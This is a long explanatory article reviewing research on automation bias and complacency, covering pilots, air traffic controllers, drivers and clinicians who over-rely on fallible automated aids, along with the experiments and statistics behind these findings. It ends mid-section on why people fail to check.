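# Automation bias and the mystification of computers: how people misplace trust in machines

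## What is automation bias, and what does a supervisor of automation do?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking other available information. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, industrial control rooms, military command and the everyday use of artificial intelligence. In all these settings, people oversee machines that are usually right, and researchers study what happens when the machine is wrong.

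Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one such occasion. Pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. One of the systems on board was the engine indication and crew alerting system, a computer that monitors the engines and displays warnings. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the system displayed a false warning of an engine fire during the trial, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

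The pilots could state the right rule and had the means to apply it, so ignorance does not explain this. Caution is also a weak explanation, because the pilots themselves said the cautious course was to keep the engine. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the equipment. The trial cannot distinguish such self-doubt from simple trust in the computer.

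### The supervisor's job

The pilots faced this choice because flying has changed, as *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes. Early airmail pilots often followed railway tracks and judged heights and distances by eye. Modern airliner crews spend little time looking out of the window or moving the controls. They spend most of their time checking that the displays agree with one another and with what the flight should look like at that moment.

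Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer does the direct work, and a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020, reprinting an older essay) compares the person's role to supervising a human subordinate. The person sets goals and limits, typically as rules such as "if this pattern appears, take that action", and the machine carries them out with its own sensors and motors.

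In the essay *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions. An airliner's crew, for example, plans a route, programs it into the flight computer, monitors the flight, diagnoses whatever goes wrong, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience.

A supervisor's mistake in programming automation may become visible only during monitoring. In 1992 an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg, and the crew apparently wanted it to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. As Mosier recounts, the control unit was in a different mode, in which the setting "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate and hit mountainous terrain several miles short of the airport. The computer had worked as programmed, so the crew could have caught the mistake only by monitoring the descent and noticing that its rate did not fit the rest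 of the approach.

Sheridan's scale of levels of automation ranks systems by how much the computer does before a person has a say. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and later versions differ in the number of levels. The version in Sheridan's *Automation as alien* (2014) has nine, ranging from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 9, where it chooses a method, carries it out and ignores the human.

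Take two aircraft on converging courses and an air traffic controller on the ground:

- At level 4 the computer recommends one solution, say that the first aircraft should climb. Nothing happens until the controller gives the instruction.
- At level 6 the computer sends the instruction itself unless the controller vetoes it within a limited time.
- At level 8 the computer picks the manoeuvre, sends the instruction and informs the controller only on request.

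If the climb is a mistake, at level 4 the controller has to act for it to do harm. At level 6 a few seconds of inattention are enough, and at level 8 the controller may never learn that there was a decision to question. Levels 2 to 5 roughly cover decision aids, which alert a person or recommend an action but leave the decision to that person. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that such tools were appearing at controllers' workstations, whereas aircraft had long had autopilots and flight management systems at higher levels. Assigning a single level to a whole cockpit can be misleading, because the autopilot steers by itself while the fire warning only alerts the crew.

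### Bias, complacency and trust

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s in work with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) applied it to errors that people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, reviews four years of research on the bias and distinguishes two errors that can follow from it.

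An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that other available information contradicts. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine made a commission error. A crew would have made an omission error if it had flown on during a real fire that the five other indicators showed but the alerting system did not report. According to Skitka, a person can make a commission error either by never looking at the other information or by looking at it and following the computer anyway.

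Both definitions depend on the word "available". Mosier points out that pilots cannot always verify their instruments, because in cloud or darkness they may have nothing outside the cockpit to compare them with. Following a wrong instrument is bias only if the person could have consulted a second source; otherwise it is bad luck.

Automation complacency is related to automation bias, but it concerns how someone spreads attention over minutes and hours rather than what they accept as grounds for a decision. A complacent person monitors an automated system less than its failures warrant, and so misses failures or notices them late. The fire-warning pilots were not complacent about the warning, since they saw it and reacted to it. The two ideas overlap in omission errors. A crew that misses a fault may have stopped looking at the gauges, or may have taken the lack of a computer alert as evidence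 that nothing was wrong, and these look alike to an observer.

Neither is the same as general slackness. Skitka and her colleagues gave people identical events with and without a decision aid. Those who had the aid missed more of the events that it failed to report, so at least that part of the problem came with the aid. The term is also now used more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as the tendency of users to rely too much on AI systems. This definition is easier to understand than the original, but it leaves out the neglected second source of information, which lets an experimenter tell a biased decision from an unlucky one.

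Deciding what counts as "too much" also requires a standard, which Lee and See (2004) provide in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because setting up the controller takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also influence what people do, regardless of how much they trust the machine.

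Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand, meaning the share of cases the system gets right. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A person who trusts an aid that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes rather than to the system as a whole. A driver with high specificity might trust a navigation system's map but distrust its arrival times. A person's average trust can therefore look about right even when they trust the machine too much in some cases and too little in others.

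### Right advice and wrong advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse), if the person could have known better | Appropriate rejection |

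Silence also fits into the table if you read it as advice that nothing needs doing. An omission error then belongs in the same cell as a commission error.

The words in brackets come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined terms for the ways people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to fail to monitor it and to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. Both words describe patterns of conduct, so they cover more than single cells of the table. For example, an operator who switches off a good system for a whole shift is disusing it without rejecting any particular piece of advice. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

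False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches it every time but also sounds in 1 percent of the healthy cases. Over 1,000 checks, the alarm will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who stops responding is right that most of the alarms are false, but will ignore the real fault as well.

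The table sorts outcomes and reveals little about habits. When the system is right, a person who accepts every recommendation unread lands in the top left cell, and so does a colleague who checks each one. Their outcomes differ only when the advice is wrong. A good system rarely gives wrong advice, so experimenters plant errors, as they did with the engine fire.

Parasuraman and Riley also call it "abuse" when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks remain, which can encourage both misuse and disuse of the automation.

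### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had worked out the consequences of such design fourteen years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants them out of the system. The designer automates every task he or she knows how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks, and has to monitor the machine and perhaps take over when it fails.

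Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill decays without use. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have become inexperienced again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more than ordinary skill when they have less of it. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they use less often.

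Operators also lose short-term knowledge of the process. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly step in for the automatic system doesn't have that time, and has to make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was the more hopeless of the operator's two duties, though it looks easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until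 the trend is beyond control. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, yet the designers installed the computer because they considered human judgement inadequate for the job.

Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That seems right for fast control of a complex plant, but it is too strong for the fire warning, where the other indicators were in the cockpit and comparing them did not require a computer's speed. Her argument shows why a supervisor may be unable to check, whereas automation bias concerns supervisors who can check but don't. The first problem can make the second more likely, because a person out of practice finds checking slower and less conclusive, and so has more reason to skip it.

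Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. She also repeated a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She reasoned from other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, and reported no experiment of her own. Later research on pilots gave her argument some support. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on a study in which pilots who relied too much on automation could lose the critical thinking needed in unexpected situations.

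A supervisor who cannot follow what a computer is doing may also mystify it, which means crediting it with powers, knowledge or authority it lacks. Sheridan listed mystification among the ways automation alienates people from their work.

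## How well do people notice when an automatic system fails?

If Bainbridge was right, people should be poor at catching the failures of a machine that usually works. An early test by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), found only a brief effect. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students worked unaided. The other half had a computer that announced such pairs, and the experimenters warned them that it would probably miss a few.

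The computer missed two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. The 20 aided students had 40 chances in total to catch a miss, and they caught 35. The unaided students found the same two pairs 36 times out of 40. At the first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds on average and the unaided students 14, partly because a few aided students took very long. At the second failure, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to tell apart.

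Thackray and Touchstone had instead expected students to depend more on the computer as the session went on. They suggested that the students took their role as a backup seriously, and both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. The students may also have had little reason to look away, because they had to watch the same labels for another event, three Xs in place of an altitude. They may also have learned from the first miss that the warning about the computer was true.

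### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty participants complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did two tasks by hand, continually correcting a drifting marker (the tracking task) and managing the aircraft's fuel. The computer monitored the engines for malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

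For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the high and low levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady system were much worse at noticing its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, reports that they detected 33 percent of failures, compared with 82 percent for participants whose system's reliability changed.

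Suppose a system catches 700 out of 1,000 malfunctions and leaves 300 to the person. Someone who catches 82 percent of those misses 54, while someone who catches 33 percent misses 201, even though the system works equally well in both cases.

In a second experiment, the participants watched only the engines. They detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the system's reliability was steady, so the failures were not hard to see. This result fits the one from the radar screen, where the students also watched a single display.

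Extra tasks matter because each look at the engine display takes time from something else. The error in a tracking task starts growing as soon as you look away, but skipping a look at the engines usually has no effect because the computer has already dealt with any malfunction. Parasuraman and Manzey later built a theory of attention on this pattern.

Steady performance gives people little reason to change how often they check a system. When a system's reliability varies, each drop produces a run of failures, and each failure people notice reminds them to check more often. People do seem to respond to such changes. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which participants classified vessels with the help of an automated aid. When the aid was right 75 percent of the time throughout, participants accepted more of its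 answers as the session went on. When its reliability changed between 95 and 55 percent, their acceptance fell sharply after a drop in reliability but recovered slowly after a rise.

### Why better systems get less scrutiny

People also catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. May and colleagues (1993) varied the reliability of an automated system and found that participants detected more of its failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who monitored by hand. An operator whose system misses one malfunction in ten regularly gets reminders to look and practice in recognising a miss. If the system misses one in 10,000, the operator may work for months without either.

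Schuler's own analysis shows the change in checking more directly. It combines 22 studies in which people used an automated aid for one task while doing another by hand. The more often the aid's alarms were genuine, the less often people checked the evidence before acting on them. People also checked less when the aid was silent if its silence more reliably meant that nothing was wrong. However, only three of the studies measured how often people checked after an alarm, and only two measured how often they checked during silence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

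A more reliable system can let fewer faults through overall even if its operator stops checking it. If a system misses ten faults in 100 and its operator catches half of those, five get through. If a better system misses only one in 100 and its operator never looks, one gets through. Researchers disagree about whether that operator is wrong not to look. But nobody will catch the fault that the system misses, and it may be serious.

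### Display position, practice and rare failures

In the 1993 experiment the engine display was at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so participants may have missed failures simply because they were looking elsewhere. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh and colleagues, 1997) tested this by moving the display to the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three tasks. For six of them, the computer caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions throughout; for the other six, its rate alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. The six with the steady system still monitored it poorly.

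Each of the two groups had only six people, but the result matches the earlier one and suggests that having a display in view is not enough to make someone check it. Singh and colleagues also looked for signs that participants had sacrificed one task for another and found none. This is some evidence against the idea that people neglect monitoring to do their other tasks better, although a modest trade-off could easily go undetected in an experiment with 12 people.

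These experiments planted many failures, which gave participants many chances to learn. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) planted one in each session, which is closer to what a real operator faces. People who also had the tracking and fuel tasks were more likely to miss it than people who only monitored. They were also more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

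Telling people how reliable the system is may not help much either. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), who had also found that people monitor highly reliable automation poorly, gave participants similar flight tasks and told them what share of malfunctions the system would detect. According to Schuler, these participants did no better than those in an earlier study who weren't told this. But other authors cite Bagheri and Jamieson as finding that complacency is worse when nobody explains the system's behaviour. People may benefit more from knowing when a system is likely to fail than from knowing how often it does.

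Drivers can also fail to step in when they have very little to do. De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people ride in a simulated car that drove itself in a column of traffic. At one point the system failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres behind the car in front. Only half took over. The rest made no response, according to de Waard's later lecture on automated driving, *Automatisch rijden*.

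Competing tasks are a poor explanation here, because the drivers reported less mental effort when the car drove itself than when they drove. The experiment also measured something slightly different from the flight studies, since a driver who did nothing may have missed the danger, or may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to brake. Participants in the flight simulation could show that they had noticed a failure by responding to it, without having to take control of a moving vehicle.

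### The 70 percent threshold

People may monitor automation badly and still do better with it than without it. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people using an imperfect aid and people doing the same work unaided, to find out how reliable a system must be for that to hold. In every study, the participants could see the raw information and knew that the aid made mistakes.

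Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the FAA. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, -1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons received 2 or -2 because the studies had tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77 percent). Aids tended to help people above that point and to make them do worse below it.

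A bad aid can be worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep using it when they would do better to ignore it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a finer measure. A score based on statistical significance treats a tiny benefit and a huge one alike, and depends heavily on how many people took part. They used the size of the effect instead, which is the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained this line:

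effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is zero at a reliability of about 65 percent. At 90 percent, the line predicts a benefit of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. The two analyses give similar thresholds, but Rein and colleagues were much less sure of theirs. When they resampled the data a million times, the 95 percent interval for the threshold ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

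The threshold also depends on very few studies. Only two of the 12 contained any results in which people did worse with the aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no threshold to estimate.

The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as how often the aid is right. In the data that Rein and colleagues collected, people whose only task was searching artificial images did far better with an aid that was right 67 percent of the time. People operating a simulated unmanned aircraft, who had several tasks, did worse with one that was right 64 percent of the time.

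A figure such as "70 percent reliable" means little until someone specifies which cases count. Rein and colleagues wanted the threshold to judge the FAA's Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft will come too close to each other. Most pairs of aircraft are never in danger, and the program is correct whenever it gives no alert about them. Its reliability was well above the threshold when the analysts counted a large set of these cases, and well below it when they counted none.

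The 70 percent threshold is best read as a warning about poor aids. It concerns average performance, so it does not show that people will catch the errors of an aid above the threshold, and the flight experiments suggest that they may miss most of them.

### False alarms and misses

A single reliability figure also hides the kind of errors a system makes. Schuler gives an example with 100 cases, 40 of which contain a real threat. The system detects 32 of the threats and misses eight. It also raises 24 false alarms in the 60 safe cases. Overall it is right 68 times out of 100, but an alarm and a silence deserve different amounts of trust:

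| | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The system sounds an alarm** | 56 | 32 | 57 percent |
| **The system is silent** | 44 | 36 | 82 percent |

Frequent false alarms make people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If a system often misses real problems, people don't trust that all is well when no alarm sounds, so they go back to watching the raw information themselves and have less time for other work.

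In simulated flights run by Dixon and Wickens (2006), participants had to watch for system failures as a side task, with an aid that was right about 67 percent of the time. They tended to do worse at monitoring when most of the aid's errors were false alarms, and worse at their other tasks when most were misses.

Other experiments suggest that the two effects overlap. Dixon and colleagues (2007) compared an aid that only raised false alarms with one that only missed failures, each right 60 percent of the time. Misses changed how people treated silence, but false alarms changed how they treated both alarms and silence. Participants whose aid raised false alarms even did worse at a manual tracking task than participants with no aid. Johnson (2004), in *Type of automation failure*, likewise found that false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. One likely reason is that people notice false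 alarms but may not notice misses.

Designers sometimes have reason to prefer false alarms to misses. In one experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots flew a tracking task while watching for other aircraft. They did better with an aid that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. The pilots may have been willing to put up with the extra alarms because checking one took only a quick look, while missing an aircraft could be fatal.

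Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that people running a simulated chemical plant could be very sensitive to misses, where a fault occurs but no alarm sounds. When the share of genuine alarms fell from 90 to 70 percent, the number of alarms that participants acted on without checking fell by about a quarter. When the share of silences that correctly meant there was no fault fell only from 98 to 93 percent, the effect on how often they trusted silence was similar.

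The cry-wolf effect also depends on how easily people can check an alarm. In another set of chemical plant experiments, Manzey and colleagues (2014) first gave participants no way to verify the alarms, and many ignored them when most were false. Once participants could look up the true state of the plant, they ignored far fewer. This was still true when checking took more effort, but they started ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. False alarms and heavy workloads can therefore make each other worse, because checking each false alarm takes time away from other work.

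### Laboratory failures and real ones

Real systems usually fail much less often than the ones in these experiments. The more reliable of Singh and colleagues' systems missed one malfunction in eight, and even the computer in the radar study missed two pairs out of 24. FAA analysts who tested Conflict Probe on about 17,000 encounters between aircraft found hardly any conflicts that it had missed completely, so they had to count late warnings as misses to have enough to study. Controllers complained mainly that the program gave too many false or unnecessary alerts.

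Experimenters make failures common because they need enough of them to measure. This probably makes people look better at noticing failures than they would be at work, since people catch fewer failures when failures are rare. But experiments could also make people look worse, because a student in a two-hour session may have only the experimenter's instructions, while professional controllers have training, colleagues and a strong reason to care about the outcome. Laboratory results are therefore more useful for showing what improves or worsens monitoring than for predicting how many failures a working crew would miss. Thackray and Touchstone thought that a definite answer might require long field studies, with experimenters planting occasional errors in real work or in highly realistic simulations.

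## How often do people miss what a decision aid misses, or follow it when it is wrong?

The monitoring experiments measured how often people missed a computer's failures. People with a decision aid can also make commission errors, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. In the first study of her NASA report, Skitka counted both kinds of error and compared people who had an aid with a group who did not.

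### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Eighty students each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond before the gauge returned to normal.

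Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right, but that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions. Anyone who noticed a conflict therefore knew to believe the gauges and the map over the aid.

Over about an hour of flying, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

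Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Both groups used the same joystick, map and gauges, so workload alone cannot explain the difference. On average, the aided students even underestimated the aid, guessing afterwards that it had announced 81 percent of events when it had announced 94 percent.

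The 3 percent figure makes unaided monitoring look better than it was. On the six unannounced events, pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. On the 88 ordinary events, only the correct response counted, and the unaided students got about 72 right while the aided students got about 83. The aided students gained more on these events than they lost from the aid's mistakes. Over all 100 events, they averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68, although this count treats every event as equally important.

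The journal version of the study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), summarises the result as unaided participants outperforming aided ones, which is true of the unannounced events but not of the total. The discussion in Skitka's NASA report gives aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent, but the averages in the same report give 59 percent. The 65 percent is probably the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

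On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in the analysis, only one followed none and nine followed all six. The study has no baseline for this error, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow. Skitka later used the same simulation with 144 other students, mainly to test remedies. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

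A button press doesn't show whether the student had looked at the gauge first. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines weak automation bias as following an aid without looking at the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it despite having looked. They compare the weak form to negligence and regard the strong form as handing one's judgement over to the machine. The count of 3.92 may include both forms. Skitka's later scenario studies tried to separate them by making both sources equally easy to see.

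### Pilots in simulators

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error as the students, who had only about ten minutes of practice, so inexperience alone may not explain the errors.

Investigators had cited improper use of checklists in several aircraft accidents, and electronic checklists were meant to help by keeping track of items the crew had skipped. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, suspected that such systems might create new problems, and tested pilots in a simulated engine emergency. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent of them did. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake, so the emergency was evidently confusing even without a computer's advice.

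The false fire warning that virtually every pilot obeyed came from a later simulation, which Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998. The pilots flew modern airliners with computerised displays. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember seeing cues they would have expected, even though those cues had not been there. The experimenters knew the cues were absent because they controlled the displays. An accident investigator who interviews a crew may not be able to tell a real check from an imagined one, so pilots' own accounts are weak evidence that they checked.

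The 1998 study also found no significant difference in errors when the experimenters held pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards. It may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable rather than an effect of feeling accountable.

Goddard's doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which reviews the research, cites a 1997 publication on pilots by Mosier and colleagues for an omission error rate of 55 percent and a commission error rate of zero. If that publication describes the same flights, the zero is hard to reconcile with the pilots' response to the false fire warning.

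### Doctors, nurses and medical students

Medical researchers can give the same case to people with and without a computer's advice, which shows how often people are wrong without it. Goddard combined four such experiments. In three, participants interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's mistaken interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were computer-generated or handwritten.

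Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent) with the computer and 172 of 407 (42 percent) without it. After weighting the four studies, Goddard estimated that the computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 44 percent).

So most of the wrong decisions would probably have happened anyway. An electrocardiogram that a computer misreads may well be hard for a doctor to read too. The evidence for the estimate is also thin, because only two of the four experiments found a clear effect on their own. The drug-order study also fits poorly, since handwritten and computer-generated orders differ in more than the authority people give a computer.

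Other studies ask clinicians for an answer before and after they consult a system. In four studies that Goddard reviewed, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In one of them, by Westbrook and colleagues (2005), this happened in 7 percent of cases, but the share of correct answers rose from 29 to 50 percent.

These rates look much lower than 54 percent because they are shares of all cases, including those where the system was helpful or the clinician was wrong from the start. They may still be too high as a measure of automation bias, because these studies did not control for people who would have changed their minds anyway.

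Some experiments found no automation bias. Moberg and colleagues (2001) studied computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on medical images. The software's false marks generally differed from people's own mistakes, so people could dismiss the marks fairly easily.

In *Automation bias*, the journal version of Goddard's review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) retrieved 13,821 papers and included 74. They concluded that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", a line that *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes in a discussion of government decisions. Goddard's thesis is more cautious, describing automation bias as often suggested but lacking clear evidence, and it notes that studies rarely stated how reliable the aid was. Both judgements can be true if the effect appears in many fields but nobody knows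 its size very well.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, applied stricter conditions. They included a study only if participants could both check the automation and do the task by hand. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six were about health care. Few of the 40 tested whether people made significantly more errors than a control group.

Lyell and Coiera's main finding is that people with a single task also show automation bias, typically when the task is diagnosis and the computer's answer is hard to verify. This complicates the idea, suggested by the flight experiments, that people miss failures because they have too many things to do. Checking whether a gauge is in its red zone takes only a glance, but checking a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram takes about as much skill as reading it yourself. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the total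 mental load matters, whether it comes from several tasks or one difficult one.

### A test with prescriptions

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested this idea on 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and an expert judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal.

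In three cases the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another three it gave no warning about that medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three there were no alerts, and the students knew this. The students could consult a trusted drug reference throughout. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

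Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49 percent of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8 percent, while incorrect alerts raised it to 78 percent. When a false alarm marked the safe medicine as dangerous, students left it out in 64 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent without alerts.

The experimenters tried to make some cases harder, either by including 17 pieces of information instead of six or by interrupting students during a short case, but neither change affected the error rates significantly. This is only weak evidence against Lyell and Coiera's suggestion, because the long cases may not have been much harder. Students without alerts missed about as many errors in the short cases (46 percent) as in the long ones (48 percent).

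The studies with a comparison group give very different rates:

| Study | Error | Without the computer's help | When the computer was wrong or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Missing an event | 3 percent | 41 percent |
| Mosier and colleagues, pilots | Shutting down the wrong engine | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Missing a dangerous medicine | 49 percent | 78 percent |
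| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | Leaving out a safe medicine | 7 percent | 64 percent |
| Goddard, four health care studies | Making a wrong decision | 42 percent | 54 percent |

The increase ranges from 12 to 57 percentage points. It varies partly because people who already make many errors without a computer have less room to get worse. A single "rate of automation bias" would therefore mean little without knowing how often people make the same error unaided.

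### Students and planted errors

Comparing students with and without an aid is a reasonable way to find out whether it causes errors, because the two groups are otherwise alike, but it is a poor guide to how many errors professionals make. Only seven of the 120 medical students had previous training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as no better than fair, so practising doctors might miss far fewer than 49 percent of the dangerous medicines.

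Experience does not have a consistent effect, so researchers cannot simply adjust the students' results to predict those of professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In the 1998 cockpit study, however, Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

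When researchers plant errors, they know that the computer was wrong and that the evidence against it was available, both of which can be hard to establish in real work. But they also decide how often the computer is wrong. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, and then 12 wrong ones among the next 40. The prescribing alerts were wrong in half the cases where they appeared. The results therefore show what people do once the computer has made a mistake, but a hospital would also need to know how often it makes them.

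Suppose 1,000 prescriptions each contain a dangerous error, and the alerts miss ten of these errors. At the medical students' rates, prescribers would overlook about eight of those ten. They would also override correct alerts for about 82 of the other 990, so about 90 errors would get through. Without alerts, about 490 would. Even if prescribers overlooked all ten errors that the alerts missed, only two more would get through.

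## Why do people not check?

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of one false warning may never have looked at the other fire indicators. Or they may have looked but not registered what the indicators showed, or registered it and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. Each leads to the same commission error but needs a different remedy. Moving the indicators closer to the warning might help a pilot who never looked at them, but not one who saw them and trusted the computer more.

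Researchers have also proposed several motives for not checking. Checking takes effort, sharing a job with a machine may make people feel less responsible for it, and people facing a possible emergency may prefer acting to waiting. More than one motive can affect the same decision, and someone who wants to save effort might skip the indicators or glance at them carelessly. Evidence for one explanation therefore doesn't always count against another.

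### An aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant

Skitka used three imaginary scenarios to test whether people fail to look at contrary evidence or discount it, seeing it but giving it too little weight. Each scenario stated both the computer's message and the gauge readings, so people who still preferred the computer would be discounting the gauges. If the preference disappeared, the errors in her flight simulation had probably come from not looking.

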